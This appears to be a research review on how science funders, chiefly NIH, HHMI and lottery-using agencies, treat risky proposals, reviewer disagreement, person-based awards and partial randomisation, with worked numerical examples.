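The other evidence comes from patents. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted how often patents cited papers from grants that NIH had renewed. Converted from their estimates, papers from the most disruptive grants drew about 2.1 times as many patent citations as papers from grants in the middle. The ratio was about 1.5 for extreme outcomes and 1.4 for pivoting, with no clear difference for standing out. The reasoning, which follows the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination, is that if the risky grants that were renewed did better than the safe ones, they probably had to meet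 a higher standard.

However, risky grants could do better on average even if the panel held all projects to the same bar. Suppose the values of safe projects are spread evenly from 4 to 6, those of risky projects are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the panel renews everything worth more than 5. The safe projects that pass are worth 5.5 on average, and the risky ones 7.5. To show that risky projects faced a higher bar, one would have to compare projects that only just passed. The result for extreme outcomes also reverses after adjusting for papers published, with the safest grants drawing more patent citations. The evidence that the penalty is excessive is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a penalty exists.

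### Novelty gets a different reception

The NIH rewarded novelty in grant renewals about as much as it penalized risk, which would fit a funder that is cautious but wants to look innovative.

Other studies suggest that funders like novelty only up to a point. In a 2020 study, Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya (who became NIH's director in 2025) measured the age of the ideas that biomedical papers built on. Papers using fairly new ideas had NIH funding more often than papers using old ones, but papers using the very newest ideas had it less often than papers whose ideas were at least seven years old. Because the study used published papers, its results reflect what scientists chose to propose as well as what NIH chose to fund.

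*Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2022) examined applicants to the European Research Council, which the EU set up to fund ambitious research. Applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win, mainly because of the early-career competitions. The study measured the novelty of applicants' past work, not of their proposals, so a scientist with a record of novel work who submitted a cautious plan would count as novel.

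In the closest study of actual proposals, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real competition for ideas on endocrine disease at a medical school. It drew 150 short proposals, and the top 12 each won $2,500 and a better chance at a share of $1 million in seed grants. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 reviewers, who scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or seeing one another's scores.

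Here novelty meant the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. Scores rose with novelty among less novel proposals, then fell sharply for the most novel fifth. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier version of the work, reported that perceived lack of feasibility could explain only a minority of the penalty.

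Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, but they could not randomly assign novelty, so their novelty result is weaker evidence than an experiment would usually provide. It comes from comparing different proposals, using only the 689 scores for which they had enough information about the applicant, and adjusting for topic, publication record and features of the text. They acknowledge that highly novel proposals may simply have been less promising.

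These findings don't contradict Azoulay and Greenblatt's as much as they seem to. A combination that nobody has ever published is more extreme than one that first appeared within the past three years, which is what counts as novel in the NIH study. The NIH data also include only grants that had already passed one review, which probably removed the strangest proposals. A funder could easily reward moderate novelty and reject the extreme kind.

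### How reviewers react to risk

The causal claim that Boudreau and colleagues' experiment supports is that reviewers give lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. The reviewer closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point out of ten lower than the furthest reviewer did. Using only the closest experts' scores would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places in the ranking of 150.

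Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. Self-interest fits the data less well, since reviewers protecting their own research area should have treated conventional proposals and proposals near their own work similarly, and they didn't. A harsh expert isn't necessarily wrong, though, as Boudreau and colleagues found signs that the experts' rankings were more meaningful than averages over larger, less expert groups, particularly for the best proposals.

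Gallo and Schmaling tested the effect of risk more directly in *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to score an imaginary proposal based on a colleague's written comments. Everyone scored a standard version and one with added risk: an investigator with little experience of leading research, a plan without pilot studies, or both. The odds of a worse score were about 15 times higher with the inexperienced investigator, 22 times higher without pilot studies, and 36 times higher with both. The margins of error are very wide (3.4 to 66 for the inexperienced investigator), but all of them indicate worse scores for the riskier versions. Reviewers' openness to new experience, as measured by a personality test, made no difference.

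The effect sizes are unreliable because each reviewer saw both versions, which would have made the added weakness conspicuous. A missing pilot study is a gap in the evidence, and reviewers who mark it down may be doing what the funder asked. The experiment doesn't show how they would treat a well-prepared proposal based on an idea that most of the field thinks is wrong.

*Risk evaluation in peer review of grant applications* (Gallo, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey in which 58% of reviewers said the risks of innovative research affected their scores, while only 27% of applicants remembered any comment about risk in their latest feedback. Of the scientists invited to take the survey, 9.4% responded, and people with complaints about peer review may have been more likely to answer. If the gap is real, some applicants lose points for risk without finding out.

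Discussion between reviewers can add to the effect. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a field experiment by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022), in which reviewers saw other people's scores and could then change their own. They lowered their scores more after seeing worse ones than they raised them after seeing better ones. For example, two proposals could both average 6 out of 10, one because every reviewer gave it 6 and the other because half gave it 8 and half gave it 4. If the reviewers who gave 8 then lowered their scores by two points and those who gave 4 raised theirs by one, the second proposal's average would fall to 5.5 while the first stayed at 6, although nobody had learned anything new about the science.

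### Some risky proposals are weak

The main defense of reviewers is that they usually can't tell a brilliant long shot from a bad idea. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals without pilot data. Twenty have a 30% chance of producing a result worth 10, so each is worth 3 on average. The other eighty have a 1% chance, so each is worth 0.1. If reviewers can't separate the two kinds, they should value every proposal at the average, 0.68, and are right to prefer a safe project worth 1. This loses the twenty good ideas, but telling reviewers to take more risks would make things worse. Paying for cheap pilot studies to identify the good ideas would help more.

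Azoulay and Greenblatt cite research suggesting that scientists overestimate their projects' chances of success, which would justify some skepticism from review panels. They accept that society may benefit from a higher bar for risky work if that bar filters out failures that teach little.

When a risky project has failed and comes up for renewal, it is often best to spend the next grant on something else, even if the project was worth trying. But scientists who expect this will take fewer risks in the first place, as in the two-period example earlier. A funder therefore can't judge its renewal policy only by whether each decision was reasonable when it was made.

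### Averaging against championing

When a funder ranks proposals by their mean score, one very low score can outweigh two very high ones. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of 10. One proposal gets 7, 7 and 7, and the other gets 10, 9 and 1. The first wins on the mean, 7 to about 6.7. The second wins if the funder uses the median (9 against 7), drops each proposal's lowest score before averaging (9.5 against 7), or backs any proposal that at least one reviewer rates a 9 or 10.

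Funding any proposal that one reviewer champions lets through more mediocre proposals as panels grow. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of giving a mediocre proposal a top score, 14% of mediocre proposals will find a champion on a panel of three, and 64% will on a panel of twenty. Reviewers could also trade favors or inflate their scores if they knew that one top score was enough. A funder would probably have to limit how many proposals each reviewer can champion, for example to one per round.

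*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) tested which projects scientists would fund if they could see the full spread of reviewer scores. Active biomedical researchers who had held NIH grants ranked projects for funding in sets of four. Each project had a real, anonymized summary and 30 invented reviewer scores. The scores were assigned at random, so the study could separate the effect of reviewer disagreement from the appeal of the projects.

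Participants preferred projects that reviewers disagreed about. They would accept an average score 0.1 points worse for one extra unit of variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. In the example above, the scores of 10, 9 and 1 have a variance of about 16. Applied loosely, the preference would add 1.6 points, raising the disputed proposal from 6.7 to 8.3, above the unanimous 7. The preference is moderate, though. The NIH panel's scores described earlier, split between 1 and 5, have a variance of 4, which would improve their average only from 3 to 2.6, still worse than a unanimous 2.

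Closeness to the subject made participants more tolerant of disagreement. This seems to conflict with Boudreau and colleagues' finding that experts score proposals close to their own expertise more harshly. But that study asked reviewers to score proposals, whereas Carson and colleagues asked participants to interpret other people's scores. An expert may see many flaws in a proposal and also understand why good scientists would disagree about it.

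Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to their own scores and to three sets of reviewer scores from earlier studies. About 58% of projects changed rank, but on average only 5% of funding decisions changed with the preferences of all participants, and 10% with those of the closest experts. The figure reached 20% in some settings when money was tight. So averaging probably isn't the main reason that funders turn down bold work, although 5% to 10% of NIH's grants is a lot of research.

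Tight budgets also weaken the preference for projects that reviewers disagree about. In a second experiment, participants built a portfolio and then had to cut it, and they tended to drop the disputed projects. Participants who received extra money didn't add more disputed projects. With R01 success rates at 13% in 2025, NIH panels are in the same position as the participants who had to make cuts.

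These were hypothetical choices by people who didn't have to explain a failure to anyone, and their preference for disputed proposals doesn't show that those proposals turn out better. Nobody outside NIH can check whether its disputed projects did, because the agency has not released individual scores and, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt, destroys them to protect reviewers' confidentiality. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a study of venture competitions in which disagreement predicted a startup's success, but startups differ from grants in many ways. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews the experiments on peer review and names the combining of individual judgments into decisions as an especially neglected subject.

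### The proposals that nobody submits

A panel can discourage bold proposals even if it isn't risk-averse and combines its scores perfectly. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom explain why in a theoretical paper, *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021). Reviewers of a proposal have to rely on their beliefs about what will happen, while reviewers of finished work can see the results.

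For example, imagine a scientist who thinks an unpopular hypothesis has a 50% chance of being right, while most of the field puts it at 5%. Proving it would be worth 10. The scientist also has a safe project with a 90% chance of a result worth 2. The scientist calculates an expected value of 5 for the bold project and 1.8 for the safe one, but the panel, sharing the field's view, values the bold project at only 0.5. Even though the panel judges purely by average return, as the portfolio argument recommends, it will pick the safe project. A scientist who knows this will propose the safe one. Journals treat the same scientist differently, since a successful experiment is more valuable when the field didn't expect the result.

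A review panel can't fund an idea that only the applicant believes in. This saves money when the applicant is wrong, but some important discoveries start out as ideas that only one person believes in.

This mechanism is plausible, and scientists often report it. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% said they would have changed their research substantially if funders' demands had not constrained them. Grant records can't confirm the mechanism, but the lower renewal rates give scientists a reason to be careful. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that young researchers learn this caution from mentors who depend on NIH.

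However, scientists who propose safe work don't always do safe work. Only about 40% of the papers that the scientists in Azoulay and Greenblatt's study published during a grant cycle credited that grant, so most had other projects running, and some probably spent their grants on ideas that reviewers disliked, as Capecchi did. Laboratory work is therefore less cautious than self-censored proposals suggest, though nobody has measured by how much. The work of scientists who don't have to propose a project is a better guide to what scientists would do with more freedom.

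## Does funding people instead of projects lead to bolder research?

Funding people probably leads to bolder research, at least when the people are already successful and have secure jobs. The main evidence is a study of HHMI investigators, who moved further from their earlier topics than similar scientists with NIH grants and published many more highly cited papers. But HHMI picks scientists for their promise and gives them more money, time, feedback and freedom, so we can't tell from the study which of these mattered. A survey experiment that varied only the length and size of grants found small effects.

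### Manso's model

The economist Gustavo Manso modeled a funder who pays someone to work over several periods. In each period, that person can use a familiar method, try a new one, or do very little. In this model, the best contract for encouraging exploration tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success.

The two-period laboratory from earlier shows why both parts matter. Its familiar method yields one result per period, and the new method has a one-in-four chance of yielding three. Suppose the funder guarantees support for both periods but rewards only the second period's results. A scientist who uses the familiar method in the second period gets credit for one result, whether they used it in the first period or did nothing. A scientist who tries the new method first gets credit for three results if it works and one if it doesn't, since they can return to the familiar method. That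 averages 1.5 results, so exploring earns the most credit on average.

If a funder guaranteed support but never rewarded success, a scientist could do nothing and claim that an experiment had failed. If it rewarded late success but closed laboratories after poor early results, few scientists exploring new ideas would last long enough to receive the reward.

A funding guarantee stops the funder from moving money away from a failed project, but in Manso's model the funder can still gain by offering one. Feedback also helps, because it lets scientists abandon bad ideas sooner.

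Some evidence from business fits the model. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) cites a study in which companies that gave their research heads more long-term pay had more heavily cited patents, while short-term incentives made no difference. In another study it cites, startups with more patient venture investors were more innovative. Both findings are correlations, and patient investors may simply pick more innovative startups.

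### The HHMI study

HHMI's investigator program resembles the contract in Manso's model. In the mid-1990s most appointments lasted five years, and HHMI ended 15.5% of them at the first review, compared with about 28% at the second. Azoulay and colleagues found that a scientist's publications had no detectable effect on the first renewal decision. At the second review, each extra paper in the top 1% by citations raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points. Investigators submitted only their five best papers, so they gained little from publishing many minor ones.

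Investigators who lost their appointment got two more years of money while they looked for other support. The extra money also protects their staff. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes research finding that, in laboratories with a single NIH grant, a funding gap cut the relative earnings of the people working there by 20%. People in laboratories with more than one NIH grant had no such losses.

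Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the runners-up, so they compared the investigators with 393 winners of five prestigious early-career prizes, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. The prize committees also chose people for their promise, but the prize money was only about 35% of a typical R01, and the winners still had to compete for other grants.

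The HHMI investigators had already published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, gender, degree and type of laboratory. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no prize winner matched and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

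They then gave more weight to prize winners with a higher estimated chance of being selected by HHMI. The weight is proportional to that chance divided by one minus that chance, so a prize winner with a 50% chance counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. They combined this weighting with difference-in-differences.

The table shows how much more the HHMI investigators published than the prize winners under each method.

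| Method | All papers | Top 5% by citations | Top 1% by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 52% | 108% | 162% |
| Weighted comparison | 25% | 67% | 126% |
| Difference-in-differences | 19% | 34% | 44% |
| Weighted difference-in-differences | 39% | 55% | 97% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the estimates in the last row, and people usually quote its 96% gain in top-1% papers. The margin of error on that figure runs from about 23% to 215%, and plain difference-in-differences gives an estimate less than half as large. But the gain is largest among the most highly cited papers under every method, so that pattern is more reliable than any single number.

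The HHMI investigators also published about 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before appointment. Azoulay and colleagues stress this result because risk-taking should produce more failures, and the increase is harder to explain if HHMI simply picked talented people.

The flop result is weaker than it looks, because people who write more papers usually write more bad ones. The flop estimates compare levels of output, not changes in it. In the weighted comparisons, HHMI investigators had 31% to 37% more flops and about 25% more papers overall. The two increases are hard to tell apart because the margins of error are so wide. The estimated rise in papers in the least-cited quarter was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The study therefore provides decent evidence that HHMI investigators had more hits, but little evidence that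 they had more flops per paper.

The investigators' topics changed too. Azoulay and colleagues found that the investigators' keywords from before and after appointment overlapped about 10% less than the prize winners' did. A wider range of journals cited the investigators' work, and their keywords were slightly newer. Some of the lower overlap could come from higher output, since a laboratory that publishes more will pick up new keywords faster.

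These gains appeared only after four to five years. For the first three years after appointment, the two groups published at about the same rate, and the prize winners may even have been slightly ahead on highly cited papers, so a funder that evaluated the program after three years would have found no benefit. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about the delay. Some had waited for their first renewal before branching out, while others had been eager to start on a new disease, model organism or discipline.

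### Would they have done as well without HHMI?

The weighting works only if Azoulay and colleagues measured everything that influenced HHMI's choices, and they probably didn't. HHMI's jury looked closely at each finalist's plans, while Azoulay and colleagues had publication counts, funding records and demographic data. Their best model accounts for only about 16% of the variation in who got appointed.

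The most detailed outside critique, on the blog Nintil, compares the problem to choosing fund managers. Some managers with excellent records are skilled and others were lucky, and the records alone don't show which. If HHMI's jury could spot the skilled scientists, the matched prize winners would include more of the lucky ones, whose output would later fall back to normal.

For example, suppose every scientist in both groups published two top papers in the past few years. All the HHMI investigators and half the prize winners can keep up that rate, but the other prize winners were lucky and will normally publish one. Over the next few years, the prize winners will average 1.5 top papers and the HHMI investigators two, so HHMI will appear to have raised output by a third even if its money did nothing. Nintil's writer points out that the prize winners' output of top papers did decline after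 the comparison began, and that the study doesn't explain why.

The timing counts against this explanation, since luck should run out fairly quickly but the two groups kept pace for three years. The timing would fit better if the jury could spot scientists who were about to branch out. Azoulay and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but reply that the two groups had been working on equally novel topics before the appointments and that similar people sat on the HHMI and prize juries.

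Scientists who like exploring might also have sought out HHMI. Azoulay and colleagues think this is unlikely because universities chose the nominees and could put forward only a few. Nintil's writer objects that universities would have known what HHMI liked, and adds that scientists can now apply directly.

Nintil's critique probably misreads the change in keyword age as 0.027 years, which would be negligible. Judging by its margin of error, the figure is more likely a proportion. That would make the HHMI investigators' keywords about 2.7%, or seven months, newer than those of the prize winners, which averaged 23 years old. This is still a small difference.

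### Freedom, money or time?

Even if HHMI caused the improvement, the freedom it gave investigators may not have been the reason. Investigators also got generous budgets, longer appointments, advice from eminent reviewers, annual meetings with one another, and prestige. Azoulay and colleagues cite their own related work suggesting that prestige had only a modest effect on citations. HHMI laboratories also seem to have attracted better trainees. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners trained 90.

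The cost of the awards is the hardest objection to set aside. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. This doesn't undermine the finding that HHMI investigators changed research direction, and paper counts are a poor measure of bold research. But a funder choosing between ten long awards and twenty ordinary grants needs to know what the ten additional scientists would have done with the money.

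The 73 investigators were also an elite group, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to most scientists eligible for grants. They add that the feedback would probably get worse if a larger program needed many more eminent reviewers. They also say that their results aren't a criticism of NIH, which has to spread money across many institutions and defend its choices to Congress.

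### Do longer or larger grants change scientists' plans?

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the effects of a grant's length and size by asking scientists about imaginary grants. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 US universities and analyzed 4,175 responses. Each professor imagined receiving between $100,000 and $2 million to spend over two to ten years, with the amount and length assigned at random. The professors chose the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five: take on riskier projects, work faster, move into less related topics, expand ongoing projects, or make their work more accurate.

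Longer grants had no detectable effect on risk-taking for the average professor, but they made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Myers and Tham estimate that doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among other professors. Untenured professors may face a tenure decision long before a ten-year grant could produce results, so their university might not tolerate an early failure, in Manso's terms, even though their funder would.

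Larger grants mostly went to existing work. Increasing the grant from $100,000 to $2 million raised the share of professors who would expand ongoing projects by about eight percentage points and lowered the share who would try new directions by about five, although the second result is less certain. Companies do almost the opposite, and tend to explore more after a sudden gain in cash. Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need things that are hard to buy quickly, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a new direction can use only a limited amount of money at first.

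Realistic changes, such as making a grant 15% to 30% longer or larger, changed each of these choices by only one or two percentage points. The professors also valued money much more than time. On average, they would give up about $57,000, or 7% of a grant, for an extra year.

Risk-averse professors valued the extra years more than others did, so a funder that wants bolder research might attract more cautious applicants if it offers longer grants with less money. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

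Only about 3% of the professors surveyed replied, although the researchers used randomly assigned incentives and reminders to check for response bias and found little. The professors were also predicting what they would do with hypothetical money, and those who want to seem adventurous may overstate their appetite for risk.

The result for tenured professors fits the HHMI study, since most investigators in that study were close to a tenure decision or past it. The result for larger grants suggests that HHMI's extra money wasn't the reason its investigators moved into new topics. But Myers and Tham told every professor that the imaginary grant could pay for any research project, which gave them all the freedom of a person-based award. The survey therefore can't show what effect that freedom has.

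### NIH's version: the MIRA

NIH's largest experiment with person-based funding is the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), a type of R35 grant. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the NIH institute that funds much basic biomedical research, made the first awards in 2016. A MIRA supports all of a scientist's research that falls within the institute's remit. Holders must devote 51% of their research effort to it and can hold almost no other NIGMS grants, according to NIGMS's *Funding Outcomes*.

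MIRA holders are much less likely than R01 holders to lose their funding. NIGMS's *MIRA Renewals* (2022) reports that the institute renewed 86% of the MIRAs that came up for renewal in fiscal 2021, the first year any did, compared with 45% of R01s. At those rates, a laboratory would have a 74% chance of winning two renewals in a row with MIRAs and a 21% chance with R01s.

Some of that gap comes from who held the awards. In MIRA's first two years, NIGMS accepted established scientists only if they already had two of its R01s or one worth more than $400,000 a year. Their MIRA renewal rate was 94%, compared with 48% for established scientists renewing R01s, but the MIRA group was already unusually successful.

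The figures for scientists renewing their first major grant are more informative, because that restriction didn't apply to them. NIGMS renewed 72% of their MIRAs and 33% of their R01s. Early-career applicants had fairly similar odds of getting in, with 29% of MIRA applications succeeding in the first two years and 25% of R01 applications in 2015. The gap in renewal rates is therefore probably due to more forgiving MIRA panels, not just better scientists.

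A high renewal rate provides the tolerance for failure in Manso's model, but it doesn't show that MIRA holders do bolder research. Comparing their publications with those of R01 holders wouldn't settle the question either, because scientists choose which award to apply for. When NIGMS compared how often the two groups apply to other parts of NIH, it matched established scientists by race and ethnicity, gender, time since their first R01 and average funding, none of which measures willingness to explore new ideas. Some universities also press their scientists to hold several R01s (NIGMS, 2024), so those who take a MIRA may work at different institutions or care less about building a large laboratory.

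A MIRA also changes how much money scientists get and for how long. Most NIGMS scientists have only one R01 from the institute, and for them a MIRA usually means more money and an extra year. Nearly all early-career MIRA holders got $250,000 a year, while the median early-career R01 paid $210,000. Myers and Tham describe a MIRA as an offer of more time and less money, which was true for some of the best-funded scientists. Those who exchanged R01s worth at least $400,000 a year for a MIRA in fiscal 2021 typically took a cut of about 11%.

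As NIH expands the R35, it could test whether the award makes research bolder by choosing recipients by lottery from applicants of similar quality, then comparing the winners' research topics with the losers' several years later. Without a lottery or something similar, every later comparison will have the same selection problem as the HHMI study.

### The Pioneer Award

NIH created the Director's Pioneer Award for unusually ambitious research that other funders might not support. Applicants describe a broad direction rather than a detailed set of experiments, and winners get about $700,000 a year for up to five years.

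The blog Nintil summarizes an evaluation of 35 scientists who won the NIH Director's Pioneer Award between 2004 and 2006. The evaluators compared them with HHMI investigators, finalists who missed out, matched R01 holders and a random sample of R01 holders. They also had 94 experts rate 1,923 of these scientists' best papers for impact and innovation, so the comparison didn't rely only on citations.

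Pioneer winners and HHMI investigators ranked highest, at about the same level, followed by the finalists, the matched R01 holders and the random sample. A matched R01 holder rated near the top of that group did about as well as a Pioneer winner near the bottom quarter. Some Pioneer projects were risky. In an earlier evaluation, six of 21 winners thought their project had failed, and seven had changed their plans.

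The finalists should have been the best comparison group, but they had slightly fewer citations than the winners before the award. The reviewers may also have turned down excellent scientists whose plans were conventional. One reviewer praised a candidate's ideas but saw little departure from the candidate's current work. The evaluation can't show whether the award made winners bolder or the reviewers chose people who were already bold.

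Many applicants didn't need the award to pursue their ideas. Among those turned down, 80% went ahead at least partly, using other grants or working without funding, and 24% carried out the whole plan. A funder that credits its award for every success by a winner will therefore overstate what it achieved.

The Pioneer Award also did poorly per dollar. The 35 winners published fewer than 300 papers in total, and the same money spent on random R01s would have produced about twice as many. Most of the random groups of R01s the evaluators drew also received more citations in total. Pioneer winners had more papers with extremely high citation counts than the matched R01 holders, which may be what a funder of ambitious research wants. But Nintil's writer found no figures for the number of such papers per dollar, which would be the most important comparison.

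### Scientists on NIH's own payroll

Scientists in NIH's own laboratories don't apply for grants. NIH pays for their laboratories, and outside experts review their performance, usually every four years. In *Scientific Grant Funding*, a review of economic research on grants, Azoulay and Li (2020) wrote that they knew of no empirical evidence on whether this "intramural" funding works better or worse than NIH's "extramural" grants to universities.

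Zheng, Yang and colleagues, in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, studied 1,594 intramural projects and 97,054 extramural grants from 2009 to 2019, along with the 621,138 papers that credited them. They adjusted for topic and the scientists' records and collaborations, and repeated the analysis with matched pairs. Per dollar, grants to universities produced more papers and citations, while intramural projects produced more citations from clinical studies.

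Longer intramural projects were less focused on humans than longer university grants, so NIH's own scientists studying patients more often doesn't seem to explain this result. Universities also bear some research costs themselves, which makes their grants look cheaper. When Zheng and colleagues raised overhead costs by 30% to allow for this, the universities' advantage shrank but didn't disappear.

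None of the five measures covers novelty, risk or changes of direction, so we can learn little about boldness from the results. NIH also hires its own scientists partly for how well their work fits the agency's goals, which could explain the clinical citations even if long-term funding had no effect on them. At most, the study shows that secure funding without grant applications doesn't automatically produce more papers per dollar, and that counting papers can miss something the funder cares about.

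### Patience or early exits?

Some economists recommend almost the opposite of Manso's contract. In *Designing Scientific Grants* (2024), Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser stress the value of staged grants, in which the funder pays part of the money first and the rest later. In a 2015 model by Eeva Vilkkumaa and colleagues, cited on Nintil, a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that don't look promising.

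The disagreement depends on whether scientists adjust their plans to the funder's patience. If they don't, ending failing projects early is clearly efficient, because the money can go to better ones. If scientists propose slow or uncertain projects only when they expect to have time to finish them, a funder that cuts projects quickly will never see those proposals. The small effects Myers and Tham found suggest that most professors wouldn't adjust much, at least to modest changes. Tenured professors seem to be an exception when grants get much longer, and HHMI's investigators may have been another.

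A funder could combine the two approaches by making small grants for many untested ideas and a few long commitments to people who have shown they can use long-term funding. The delay in the HHMI results suggests that these commitments should last well beyond three years.

Funders have often started or ended person-based programs without finding out whether they worked. Canada's health research agency spent about $100 million of its $600 million annual budget on seven-year Foundation Grants, then decided to end them because the money was unevenly spread by gender, field and institution. That was a legitimate reason, but Nintil found no analysis of whether the grants had led to better science.

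Two newer British projects may help answer this question. In "People or Projects", Ohid Yaqub of the University of Sussex will study how the two styles of funding affect researchers and their work (UKRI, *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects*, 2025). "Tracking stars and unicorns" will use UKRI's records to estimate the returns to early-career fellowships and team grants (UKRI, *Data for Metascience successful research projects*, 2025). The University of Bristol describes the "stars" as research careers and the "unicorns" as high-risk, novel ideas. The case for backing careers is that earlier research has found signs that identify high-performing people, while it is much harder to predict early which ideas will succeed.

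The second project will cover unfunded applications as well as funded ones. Azoulay and colleagues had no data on HHMI's unfunded applicants, so they had to use prize winners as a comparison group. If UKRI's records include reviewers' scores, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. That would be a fairer test than any of the studies of HHMI, the MIRA or the Pioneer Award.

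## What changes when grants are awarded partly by lottery?

Partial randomization seems to attract more applicants and to spread awards over a slightly more varied group of people and institutions. Nobody has shown that it leads to more novel research, and there is little evidence that it saves time. It does let a funder fairly measure what its own grants achieve.

*A Partial History of Partial Randomisation* (Stafford, 2024) quotes a 1998 article in *The Lancet* by D. S. Greenberg, who suggested officially awarding grants by chance and reviewing the resulting science after a few years. New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to try a lottery, with its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) also lists the European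 Research Council, Science Foundation Ireland, the British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation as funders that have tried it.

Supporters of partial lotteries argue that reviewers can weed out weak applications but can't reliably rank the good ones, so a draw among the good ones loses little. They also argue that researchers waste time competing for a high rank, and that a draw would save some of that time. Reviewers' dislike of risk makes lotteries more appealing, but neither argument depends on it.

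### How much do scores near the funding line mean?

The strongest evidence in favor of peer-review scores comes from a 2015 study by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, which appears with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* They followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, comparing grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year and adjusting for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. The relationship was steepest among the best-scored grants.

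In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in these data with scores at the 20th percentile or better and concluded that the scores did a poor job of separating productive grants from unproductive ones. In *Research Funding*, Fang and Casadevall call the scores scarcely better than chance within this range.

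Both findings can be true, because Li and Agha measured an average difference while Fang and colleagues asked how well scores distinguish individual grants. Citations vary widely between grants, with a median of 116 and a mean of 291 in Li and Agha's data. If citations follow a lognormal distribution (a standard shape for such skewed data) with that median and mean, the better-scored of two grants ten points apart will receive more citations only about 53% of the time. The spread is smaller within a single field and year, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

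A direct estimate from one NIH institute is similar. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a study of 6,873 grants from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. A grant that later produced a paper in the top tenth by citations had a better score than one that didn't about 52% of the time.

An agency making thousands of awards should care about a 15% average difference in citations between grants scored ten points apart. But applicants just above and just below a funding line usually score much closer than that. At Li and Agha's rate, a two-point gap predicts a difference of about 3% in citations, which is tiny compared with the variation between grants.

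All these studies cover only funded grants, so they can't show how well reviewers separate good applications from bad ones. In 2009, extra stimulus money briefly let the same NIH institute fund 165 R01s that would otherwise have missed its funding cutoff. Wang found no statistically significant difference in citation impact per dollar between these grants and 458 that had met the cutoff. That fits the lottery argument, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

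Wang studied 10,625 papers rejected by ICLR, a major machine learning conference. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers each year, choosing the rejected papers with the best average scores would have yielded papers about 6.6 percentile points higher in the later citation ranking than choosing at random. The scores therefore still helped predict citations among rejected papers. However, Wang's hypothetical lottery drew from all rejected papers, including poor ones that a funder would exclude, and conference reviewers see finished work instead of plans. Wang also found citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers.

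### How much do reviewers disagree?

Another way to judge the noise is to ask whether different reviewers would have chosen the same grants. Nicholas Graves, Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke took 2,705 Australian applications, 620 of which had won funding, and simulated the competition many times with different draws of reviewers' scores. Wang reports that only 9% of all applications (about 250) won every time, and that 59% of the winners (about 370) sometimes lost, so their funding depended partly on who happened to review them.

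Discussion among reviewers doesn't reliably make funding decisions more consistent. Wang cites an experiment in which Elizabeth Pier and colleagues ran NIH-style review panels. Discussion brought members of the same panel closer to agreement but moved different panels further apart. Agreement within a panel is therefore poor evidence that another panel would have reached the same decision.

Reviewer agreement varies between funders. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites scores of 0.18 to 0.37 in nine programs of the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. Yet reviewers in the EU's Marie Curie fellowship and training schemes agreed closely, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. A funder should probably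 measure its own reviewers' agreement before deciding it needs a lottery.

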